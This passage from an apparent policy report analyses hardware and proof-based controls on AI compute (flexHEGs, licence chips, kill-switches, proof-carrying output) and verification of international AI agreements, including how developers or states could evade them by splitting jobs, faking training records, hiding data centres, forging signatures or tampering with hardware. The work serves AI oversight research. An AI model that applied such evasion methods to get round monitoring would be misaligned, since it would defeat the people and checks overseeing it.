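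Tamper sensors are also improving. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) describes chips with a layer of sensors bonded to the back. If someone damages or removes the layer, the chip won't start. AMD is selling these chips for uses such as defence and data-centre networking. Companies train frontier models on large processors that give off far more heat than these chips and are harder to enclose.

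Other parts are at an earlier stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a switch that disables or slows AI chips when a separate monitor sends it an authenticated message. The AI can't reach the switch through software, but somebody still has to decide what should trigger that message.

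No AI chip on sale appears to block a program for lacking a safety proof. Existing chips can only check who signed a program, so for now a regulator would have to check the proof and then sign the program.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The 2025 reports by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe a more complete design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. Data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor on their way in and out. It could sign statements about what the AI chip had done and, if configured to, stop the chip from breaking a rule. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and might also destroy the AI chip.

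The design is mainly for checking facts about computations, such as how many operations went into training a model. But the guarantee processor can run general-purpose programs, so it could probably run a proof checker too.

FlexHEGs also address the problem of developers splitting a training job in two to avoid needing a licence. Each guarantee processor would keep a log of how many operations each chip had contributed to its data, and would attach the log to any data it sent. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries for A and B avoid counting A's operations twice and give the correct total of 3,000.

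A developer could still save a half-trained model, remove it and load it again as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore admit large amounts of unexplained data only after an inspection by an auditor or a long delay. With a limit of 10^26 operations per job and a delay of three months, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 operations by running one job after another. Slowing evasion this much may be enough if competitors are moving quickly.

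FlexHEGs could be added to some existing chips, at a cost in security:

| Change | Works on existing chips? | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software | Yes | Evidence of which programs ran | The owner can run other programs |
| New firmware (the chip's built-in software) | Often, with the manufacturer's help | Stopping a chip that has no current licence | Relies on the chip's existing protection |
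| Added parts | Probably | Watching and controlling data as it enters and leaves | Easier to disconnect than built-in parts |
| Built-in parts | No | The best security and access to data | Needs a new chip design |

Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace the network card, which connects a server's AI chips to the rest of the data centre. It already handles data moving between servers, and a company other than the chip's manufacturer could make the new version. They estimated that deployment could take two to four years if integration proved easy, and longer if manufacturers had to build the parts into new chips. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers protection around a whole data centre, using devices that intercept the traffic to and from its AI chips.

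The technology is still immature. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and classifies on-chip counting of operations as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an attacker. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is only a small part of the design. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement by jonathan h.

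Ansari also points out that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published measurements of how much it would slow the AI chip. An alternative is to scatter about 10,000 tiny licence checkers across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. An attacker would have many more components to disable, but no enclosure would protect them.

Even a perfect flexHEG could not enforce every rule. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip that searches a computer system for security flaws. The computation may look the same whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that a chip could check many safety properties of frontier models, because nobody can define those properties precisely enough.

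### A proof for each answer

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies proof-carrying code to an AI system's answers. In this framework, called proof-carrying output, an authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can decide. The AI receives signed inputs x and returns an answer y with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1, meaning that the answer complies with the rule for those inputs.

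Suppose tax is 20% of income above $10,000. If a signed form gives an income of $50,000, the AI has to prove that the tax is $8,000. It may use any method to find the answer, because an independent checker examines only the result.

Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the inputs, rule, answer, proof, checker version and time on a ledger that nobody can edit. The commitment hides these details, but the user can't change them later without detection. In an audit, the user reveals the proof, and the auditor can confirm what the user relied on and when. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving cars and recommendations.

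The framework covers only rules written in certain forms of logic. These can cover a calculation or a car's speed over a fixed period, but not free-form prose. The framework also doesn't check whether the inputs are authentic or the rule is correct. If the taxpayer in the example earned $80,000 and lied on the form, the proof that $8,000 is due would still be valid. The ledger records decisions but doesn't physically prevent anyone from acting on an unchecked answer. To prevent that, the user would need something like a provable contract.

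### A proof about the layer that checks actions

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) instead proves properties of the gatekeeper. It concerns software from McCann's own company, Mashin, for running AI workflows. A program in these workflows may consult a language model, store data and call other services, but only by sending a request to a governance layer. This layer runs four checks, carries out the request if all four pass, and then performs three further steps, such as recording what happened.

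McCann used Rocq to prove properties of a mathematical model of this layer, in about 12,000 lines with 454 theorems. The main theorem is meant to show that every outside action goes through governance, whatever the program does and however deeply programs call one another. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) adds a proof that the layer doesn't change a program's results when every check passes.

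McCann's main theorem doesn't guarantee that a program checks every action or stops after a refusal. Under McCann's definition of safety, any governance check turns on a permission flag, whatever the result, and nothing turns the flag off. A program that made one check, ignored the refusal and then took a thousand actions would count as safe. McCann's layer does check before every action and stop after a refusal, but readers learn this from its code rather than from the theorem. An examiner for a proof mandate would have to look for this kind of gap.

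McCann also notes that the theorems describe an abstract model, not the compiled program that customers run. To link the model to the program, McCann compared the running system with a formal specification on more than 70,000 random sequences of requests. The 188th random input exposed a bug in how the system handled permissions, which ordinary tests had missed. After a fix, the system matched the specification every time. Another limit McCann gives is that the checks cover permissions and levels of trust, not whether an action is wise, so an AI with permission to send email could still send a harmful one.

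### How strong an attacker to expect

Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI systems to hack computers and break codes as well as the best human hackers do today. Petrie and colleagues want their devices to withstand tampering even by states. Designers of a proof mandate should plan for attacks by both AI systems and states.

If the keys for signing licences and updates are on an office network, a skilled hacker might be able to steal enough of them to change the rules on every device without touching a chip. The signers should keep their keys offline and in separate organisations, and no single key should be enough to sign a licence or update.

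Physical protection has already failed in some cases. KU Leuven announced in 2025 that its researchers had found a fundamental hardware flaw in highly protected cloud servers. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. This is a serious weakness because the chip's owner may be the attacker and can work on it in private for months. Ansari argues that the realistic aim is to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. That works where inspectors can visit and where a few compromised chips can't do much damage.

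Errors outside the proved part can also make a contract fail. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reports that attackers can tamper with the hardware that runs major AI models so that chatbots give dangerous answers. A proof that assumes working hardware would not prevent this. A contract for a drone might also rely on a false location reading. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors, which helps unless the attacker can falsify all their readings.

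### When the check refuses by mistake

In McCann's model, a refused action makes the program hang forever. This is a safe response if the program was about to order DNA, but not if it controls a hospital ventilator. Each contract for a vital service needs a safe fallback, such as returning control to a simpler program or a person. But attackers can then target the fallback, since triggering it lets them bypass the contract.

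Destroying chips in response to tampering has a similar problem. If each chip's sensors gave a false alarm once in 100 years on average, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an enemy might also set off the alarms deliberately. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

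A hospital could lose its systems because of a late licence renewal. In the design in *Resourced Authority* (2026), a chip checks its licence locally, so a broken internet connection doesn't stop it at once, but it halts when the licence expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an expired chip could fall back to a basic set of rules, such as one that lets it work only in small groups. If the authorities can never revoke that fallback, they can't repair a flaw in it without the owner's cooperation.

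### Chips without a checker

A mandate for new chips would not affect older ones already in use, which could take years to replace. Some older chips could receive new firmware or added parts, but an owner who wanted to avoid the rule would refuse the changes. Petrie and colleagues expect that determined people will always find some uncontrolled chips, and that the proposed design could therefore govern only the AI development that needs the most computing power.

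This is a good reason to check actions as well as programs. An AI on an old chip could still write malicious software, but it couldn't get DNA from a synthesis machine that required a proof. The protection would fail if the chip's owner also found an older synthesis machine that didn't.

### Who controls the rules

The more reliably hardware enforces rules, the more power it gives to whoever sets them. A government that controlled the licences for AI chips could shut down a critical newspaper's computers, or a foreign country's hospitals. It could also require chips to report where they are and what they are doing. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse".

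The main proposed remedy is to require several states to approve every rule. Requiring more signatures makes abusive rules harder to impose, but it also lets a smaller group block decisions. If k of n signers must approve, any n − k + 1 of them can block a decision by refusing. With five signers and k set at 3, it takes three to impose a rule and three to block one. If k is raised to 4, any two can block one. If licence renewals need the same signatures, those two could shut down every chip by not signing. It would therefore be safer to require fewer signatures to renew licences under existing rules than to impose a new rule.

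Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that only verifies what a chip has done and can't stop it. They argue that this version would give states no new coercive power. It would still make surveillance easier if a government ordered owners to hand over the results, and it would leave enforcement to courts and inspectors, who may act too late.

Contracts on particular dangerous machines would concentrate less power than control over all AI chips. Someone who took control of the list of permitted DNA sequences could obstruct research or approve something dangerous, but could not switch off a country's computers. A legislature could start with contracts on those dangerous machines and require chips only to provide evidence about what they run. It could withhold the power to stop chips remotely until it had decided who would hold the keys and how a court could overrule the holders.

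## Using proofs to verify an international agreement

Chips that can supply evidence about what they run could also help rival states check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that proof certificates suit this purpose because they show, "in a way that requires minimal trust", that a system meets a specification every party can inspect. It compares this with nuclear treaties, several of which were ratified largely because states could verify that the others weren't using nuclear activities for military purposes.

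The nuclear comparison supports verification in general more than it supports proofs. Nuclear inspectors visit sites, take measurements and install cameras, and no state has ever mathematically proved to its rivals that it has no secret enrichment plant. Inspectors also depend on national intelligence agencies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than from its own work.

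### Declared and undeclared work

Verifying an AI agreement means checking that the work a state has declared is what the state says it is, and that the state hasn't done any work it didn't declare. Proofs can help a lot with the first check, but they can't show that a declaration is complete.

Proofs about one data centre cannot show that a state has no hidden ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists verifying negative claims among the main difficulties for any AI agreement.

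Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts:

| What a state has to verify | How a rival might cheat | Can proofs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | Leave forbidden data out of the record | Yes |
| Declared work follows the rule | Declare a model openly and hope nobody notices that it lacks a required test | Yes, if a computer can decide the rule |
| Known chips did nothing else | Train a secret model in a declared data centre | Partly, together with physical measurements |
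| There are no hidden chips | Build a secret data centre | No |

A party that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of secret data centres, it would build a secret data centre, and better proofs about declared work would not change that choice.

States could verify some agreements without looking for hidden work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that states might want to verify, such as that the model running on certain chips has passed agreed tests. That claim concerns only those chips. A War on the Rocks article discusses a more demanding agreement, in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and may not carry out undeclared runs of that size. To verify that ban, a state would have to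 look for undeclared runs.

### How a state could check declared work

Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes a system that states could add to existing data centres. Together with a register of chips, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Each state registers its AI chips and their locations, and inspectors confirm that the chips are there.
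2. Devices called network taps read the data passing between the servers. They compute fingerprints of the data and send only the fingerprints to the rival state.
3. The developer declares what the chips were doing at each time, for example that certain servers performed steps 5,000 to 5,020 of a training run between 14:00 and 14:10.
4. The rival picks some of these periods at random.
5. For each one, the developer loads the original data into a sealed computer system that has no outside connection. The system confirms that the data match the fingerprints and then repeats the computation. Alternatively, the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the computation is correct.
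6. The system compares the result with the rule, for example by adding up the operations in a model's history, and releases a short answer in an agreed format.

The rival must have the fingerprints before it picks the periods. Otherwise the developer could break the agreement, wait to hear which periods the rival had picked, and make up records showing compliance in those periods.

Formal proofs could help with the software in the sealed system. Cankaya assumes that a state will distrust any program it didn't write, unless the program can be formally verified. China, for example, might write the program that releases the answer and attach a proof that it can release only "pass" or "fail". The United States could run its own checker on that proof without trusting the programmers. This is Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code, with rival states as producer and receiver, and it is probably the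 best case for the claim about minimal trust. The approach doesn't extend to the hardware, so Cankaya proposes that each state distrust its rival's chips even after an inspection, and that several computers from different suppliers repeat each check.

### Repeating part of a training run

Inspectors can check a training run in segments, because each segment starts with the numbers that the previous one produced. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w × x for an input x. A training step starts with w = 2, and in the training example, x = 3 should give 9. The model predicts 6, which is 3 too low. A standard training rule then adds 0.01 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 0.18 to the weight, where 0.01 is the chosen step size, so the step ends with w = 2.18. Anyone with the starting weight, the example and the rule will get the same answer, so if the developer recorded 2.5, something is wrong.

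But a record that inspectors can reproduce may still be false. Suppose the developer reached 2.5 by training on forbidden data. It could claim that the training example paired x = 3 with 14.33. The rule would then add 0.01 × 2 × 8.33 × 3, or about 0.5, and the inspectors would get 2.5 too. Doing this for a real model would be far harder, but Baker and colleagues warn that developers may be able to fake results they never computed, and that detecting this will take further tests. One defence is to require a fingerprint of the training data before training begins, so that the developer can't choose the data to fit the result.

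Rounding causes another problem. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A large group of AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so repeating the same training run can give slightly different weights. Inspectors have to accept small differences, which gives a cheating developer some room to hide changes. Developers can use software that keeps the order the same, though this may slow training.

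### How many segments to check

Repeating every segment would take as much computing as the original work, but repeating a random sample takes much less. If 1% of the segments are false, the probability that none of 300 randomly chosen segments is false is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking 300 segments therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. That chance is almost the same whether the record has 100,000 segments or 10 million.

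| False segments | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost certain | About 30 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The smaller percentages matter for a state with many chips. Baker and colleagues focus on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. If a state with a million chips hid a project on 2,000 of them, it would falsify only 0.2% of the record, and inspectors would need about 1,500 checks for a 95% chance of finding the project.

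These figures assume that a check always recognises a false segment. If checks recognise only half of the false segments they test, 300 checks have a 78% chance, not 95%, of catching a cheat who falsified 1% of the record. Honest segments can fail too. If a hardware fault spoils one honest segment in 1,000, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one false alarm. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a stray cosmic ray. A guilty state could blame the equipment, and a nervous one could treat a fault as a treaty violation. The parties would need to agree beforehand on what follows a failed check, such as repeating it on other hardware, then checking neighbouring segments, then sending inspectors.

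Verification can deter cheating without catching every case. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography research that cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, is greater than the expected gain. If a state would lose ten times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, a detection rate a little above 10% should deter it. Deterrence works less well if the gain is enormous. War on the Rocks mentions the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would give a lasting and decisive advantage, in which case a state might accept almost any risk of being caught.

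Repeating a sample of a run takes much less computation than repeating all of it, but it can still take days. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations into 100,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them takes 3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3% of the original work. On 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, this would take about nine days.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of model computations

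With a zero-knowledge proof, the rival could check a segment on its own computers without seeing the model or the data. Most such methods turn every arithmetic step of the computation into an equation, then combine the equations into a claim that two polynomials (expressions such as x² + 3x + 1) are identical. They are identical exactly when every step is right. Two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points, so the rival picks a point at random and compares the values there. If d is a million and there are 10^19 points to choose from, a wrong computation has at most a 1 in 10^13 chance of passing. Cryptography keeps the numbers secret and stops the developer from changing the polynomials after learning the point.

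Such a proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights. A modern AI chip would finish the run in about a second or less, so the proof took on the order of a thousand times as long. Kaizen, another 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with only 10 million weights, although checking the proof took 0.13 seconds. Newer systems are probably faster, but there seems to be no reliable published figure for a frontier model.

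If proving a computation takes 1,000 times as many operations as running it, proving the 300 sampled segments would take 3 × 10^26 operations, three times as many as the whole training run. The overhead would have to fall to about 33 times to keep the proofs below 10% of the run's operations. Smaller segments would also help. With 10 million segments, 300 proofs would take only 3% as many operations as the run, even at the present overhead. But the developer would then have to save the model's state far more often, or repeat the work between saved states to recover the missing ones.

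Cankaya therefore prefers repeating the computation in a sealed system, but would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. Their big advantage is that the rival doesn't need a trusted computer inside the other state's data centre. Chinese researchers are also interested in them. Dong (2026), at Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can prove to outsiders that an event took place without revealing a model's weights or data.

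A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't expose the developer who claimed that x = 3 should give 14.33, because it would show only that the claimed example turns 2 into 2.5, which is correct. Checking whether the developer really used that example requires fingerprints that somebody recorded at the time.

### Zero-knowledge checks of nuclear warheads

The closest precedent in arms control is a method for checking that a warhead due for dismantling is real. Inspectors can't look inside because the design is secret. In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check the warhead without learning its design.

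The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The state then presents a second object and claims it has the same design. A machine fires neutrons through each object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point.

Those counts would reveal the design, so the state secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If it expects 300 neutrons to reach a detector, it sets that detector to 700. A real warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing except that the objects match. If a fake lets 400 neutrons reach that detector, it shows about 1,100. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 32, so the difference would be noticeable at one detector and obvious if similar differences appeared at many.

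A dishonest state could choose starting counts that suit the fake. To prevent this, the state has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use for which object. A set made for the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where it gives the wrong total. After five rounds, a cheating state has a 3% chance of escaping detection.

In 2016, researchers at Princeton used the method in a laboratory to tell apart different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. There is no public record of a test on a real warhead, and no treaty has used the method. This is a reason for caution about expecting an AI treaty to adopt zero-knowledge proofs soon, although software is easier to test than a warhead and companies already use such proofs in cryptocurrencies.

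The method also has the same limit as proofs about declared computing. It can show that an object is a warhead, but not how many other warheads the state has hidden.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) discusses a more encouraging precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Rival states could similarly test AI verification methods at a small, unimportant data centre before either had to rely on them.

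### Looking for undeclared work on known chips

A developer could claim that a job kept 10,000 chips busy for 30 days when it needed only 20 days, and use the other 10 for secret training. If every declared segment were genuine, rerunning a sample of them would find nothing wrong.

Power meters might help reveal secret work. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how long the declared jobs should take and how much power they should use, then comparing these estimates with measurements from the data centre. Secret work would make the declared jobs look oddly slow, or the power use oddly high. The method is limited by the precision of the estimates. If they could be wrong by 5%, the equivalent of 500 of the 10,000 chips could be doing secret work. A 5% error matters more in a state with a million chips, and it will matter more over time as developers learn to train capable models with less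 computing.

Network taps provide more detail because they record the data that servers exchange. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap that records all the traffic between chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre, while a tap further from the chips records less. If the traffic is encrypted, the developer must share the keys with the system that analyses it.

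Another approach is to make secret training impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests letting a group of chips, for example 128, exchange data quickly with one another while restricting their connection to everything else. Answering users' questions needs little outside traffic because text is compact. If the group produces 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at 4 bytes each, it needs 0.4 megabytes a second. Training a large model across many groups requires them to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, one full update is 2 million megabytes and would take 58 days to send at that rate. Developers can compress updates or send them less often, so the limit would need a large safety margin. But inspectors can check that the connection is slow without knowing anything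 about the model.

### Looking for hidden chips

A state that wants to find hidden chips can search for secret data centres or track the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, because few factories can make them, whereas a data centre can be almost anywhere and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory and later visit a random sample to confirm that they are still at their registered locations. This works best for new chips. For the millions already sold, inspectors would have to work out who owns them and where they are, and some owners would not cooperate.

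Satellite images can help, but a state could hide a data centre underground or under the sea. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have built underwater data centres, so hiring one of them could attract attention. Each precaution against detection tends to involve more people.

Some of the simplest methods rely on those people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Suppose a secret project has 100 staff, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of revealing it to a whistleblower programme, in an interview or to a foreign spy. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With only 10 staff, it falls to 10%. Secret projects could therefore become easier to hide if AI systems do more of the research, though somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centre. Assuming independence also makes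 exposure look more likely than it is, since a state would choose loyal people and watch them closely.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could question staff and examine hardware would make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as an aircraft taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. This is convincing for a data centre that inspectors can enter, but less so for one they don't know about, because they would depend on intelligence to find it.

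Several imperfect methods can be more reliable together than any one alone. If tracking chips, interviewing staff and spying each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a secret data centre, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. In practice the methods would probably fail together more often than if they were independent, because a security service able to silence its staff would also be good at catching spies.

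### How much the main studies rely on proofs

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and arrived at six "layers" of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They designed each layer to cover all four parts of the task, so the others could back it up if it failed. None of the six is a formal or zero-knowledge proof. The security features would produce signed certificates of what each chip had done, but these are attestations. One method for checking training is called "proof-of-learning", but it involves repeating parts of the run rather than proving anything formally.

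Scher and Thiergart also give formal proofs little space. They propose that a data centre account for all its chips' time and that inspectors repeat some of the work in a mutually trusted data centre. Where the technology isn't ready, they often propose more physical access instead. They discuss ways to check computations without revealing secrets, but these would mostly use secure hardware or an AI system that both sides trusted, rather than a mathematical proof.

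Shih, Song and colleagues give proofs a more prominent place in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026). The Chinese and Western researchers treat proof-based verification as one of three complementary approaches, alongside oversight and infrastructure. They write that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical ones both countries accept will take further research and testing.

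| Proposal | What it mainly relies on | Place of cryptographic or formal proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Chip security, taps, sensors and people | None of the six layers |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tracking chips, accounting for their time, inspections | Minor |
| Shih and colleagues | Oversight, proofs and infrastructure | One of three approaches |
| Cankaya | Taps, fingerprints and repeated computation | A possible later replacement for repeated computation |

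Other bodies also recommend a mixture of methods. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations scientific advisory board, lists hard-to-falsify audit trails, which may use cryptography, alongside hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection. The Oxford report outlines a scheme that uses special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

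On this evidence, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* overstates what proof certificates can do, if they are meant to verify AI agreements the way inspections verified nuclear treaties. Proof certificates could reduce the trust needed for some parts of a verification system, especially its software. For the rest, the parties would still have to trust measurements, inspectors and their own spies.

### How quickly proofs could verify an agreement

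A computer can check a proof in seconds, or less in Kaizen's case. Repeating a sample of a large training run might take days. Neither delay matters much when training takes months, provided inspectors check it as it goes along. If they wait until the end, the developer may already have copied the finished model somewhere they can't reach.

Installing the system would take far longer than using it. Engineers would have to design the taps and sensors, both sides would have to examine them for hidden functions, and factories would have to make them. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months using existing components, but this is a design goal, and nobody has built the whole system.

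States could start verifying an agreement sooner by relying on people. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new hardware, and inspectors can count chips and set up cameras once a government lets them in. A realistic agreement might therefore begin with inspections and add technical checks as they became ready. The drawback is that it would need more trust at the start than later, when the parties would probably trust each other more.

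### When AI weakens the cryptography

Attestation, fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs all depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027.

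They have not published the details. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. These are the two most common families of methods for digital signatures and agreeing on secret keys.

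If Prince is right, the effects on a verification system would vary from part to part:

- **Signatures.** Anyone able to forge a chip's signature could make it appear to have run approved software.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** Many of the most compact schemes use elliptic curves, and a developer who could break these could "prove" a false statement. Other schemes rely only on fingerprints, but their proofs are usually larger.
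- **Fingerprints.** The methods that compute them belong to a different family, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they are weaker than people thought.
- **Encrypted records.** A rival could copy them now and read them once it learns how. Cankaya's design avoids this by never letting confidential data leave the data centre, even in encrypted form.
- **Formal proofs.** A proof that a program obeys a rule doesn't depend on cryptography, so it stays valid. But a state may still need a signature to know which program a distant chip is running.

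The episode also shows how one party could gain a hidden advantage. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public, to give defenders time, but a treaty partner would have good reason to wonder whether American agencies could now forge signatures it relied on. China's laboratories might make a similar discovery and tell nobody. A verification system therefore shouldn't depend on a single cryptographic method. Each state should also keep its own copy of every fingerprint from the day it was made, so that nobody can later replace the record with a forgery.

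Moving to the new post-quantum standards is sensible but does not remove the risk. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the new methods are all relatively recent. People gain confidence in a cryptographic method by trying for years to break it, and AI may now do that work in weeks. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness should be measured by the ability to change methods quickly, not by faith in any one of them.

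It is hard to build treaty equipment whose cryptography can be replaced later. The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. Cankaya's taps have fixed functions so that hackers can't reprogram them, but this also prevents anyone from giving them a new cryptographic method. If the taps did accept updates, an attacker who could forge the old signatures could send a malicious update. The safest course may be to keep spare taps ready and have inspectors from both sides replace the old ones by hand.

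## Whether a proof requirement could be ready before a fast takeoff

A computer can check a proof in seconds, but a proof requirement also needs a specification, a law and usually new hardware, each of which can take years. A requirement for a few critical programs could probably be in force by 2028. A requirement covering whole AI models might not be possible until after 2040.

### How long each part takes

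A narrow specification can be quick to write. Anthropic's researchers reused existing fuzz tests as specifications and had proofs for 123 libraries within weeks. Official standards take much longer. The committee that wrote DO-178C and its supplement on formal methods began work in 2005 and finished in December 2011. NIST asked for post-quantum encryption methods in December 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024. Cryptographers spent much of that time trying to break the candidates, and people would need to attack a safety specification in a similar way before relying on it.

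The time laws take varies just as much. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025. The original draft had no such rules, because the Commission wrote it before ChatGPT existed. California's SB 53 took effect only about a year after it was introduced, but it mostly requires companies to publish what they do.

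Treaties take even longer. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took just under two years from the start of talks to entry into force, even though it reused much of an earlier treaty's inspection system. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after states signed it.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could add secure processors to existing AI chips in 1 to 3 years. They estimate 2 to 5 years for new secure chips, including the time to replace the chips already in use, and 3 to 15 years for "provably safe AI", meaning formal proofs that an AI agent and the AI systems overseeing it will stay within a safety specification.

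Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures, and they assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also rate provably safe AI as "medium" in feasibility. By their definition, this means fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary innovations in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the 15-year figure. Their report dates from November 2024, before AI became good at proving things about ordinary software, so some of the work may now go faster.

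| Part | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Weeks, for "the program never crashes" | About 8 years, for a full standard |
| Proofs about ordinary software | Weeks, for modest programs | Unknown, for very large ones |
| Proofs about AI agents | 3 years | 15 years |
| Devices added to existing chips | 1 year | 3 years |
| New secure chips in most data centres | 2 years | 5 years |
| Domestic law | 1 year | More than 4 years |
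| Treaty | 2 years | More than 4 years after signature |

### What people can work on at the same time

Suppose a legislature started in December 2026 and moved at the EU's pace, and engineers began work on new chips only after the law applied. The chips would be in place between 2033 and 2036. If the engineers also started in December 2026, both the law and the chips would be ready during 2031.

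Engineers can start early only if the hardware doesn't depend on the details of the law. FlexHEGs are sealed processors that could enforce many different rules, and Scher and Thiergart see it as a strength that nobody has to choose those rules in advance. The obstacle is that few chip owners will pay for devices that no law requires, so a government would have to fund the design work or promise to buy the finished devices.

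Other steps can't start until earlier ones are finished. Someone has to state a theorem before anyone can prove it, and a rival state won't rely on a device until its own engineers have taken one apart.

Which part takes longest depends on what the rule covers. For a rule about ordinary software, it will probably be the law or the standard. For a rule that chips must block unproved code, it will probably be the chips. For a rule about whole AI agents, the research will take longest, and nobody can say with much confidence when it will succeed.

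Faster AI progress makes it harder to have a proof requirement ready before a takeoff, because it brings a possible takeoff closer but speeds up only some of the preparation. It shortens the search for proofs and may help engineers design chips, but factories still need time to make millions of those chips, and legislatures still have to debate and vote.

### What could be ready by 2028, 2030 and 2040

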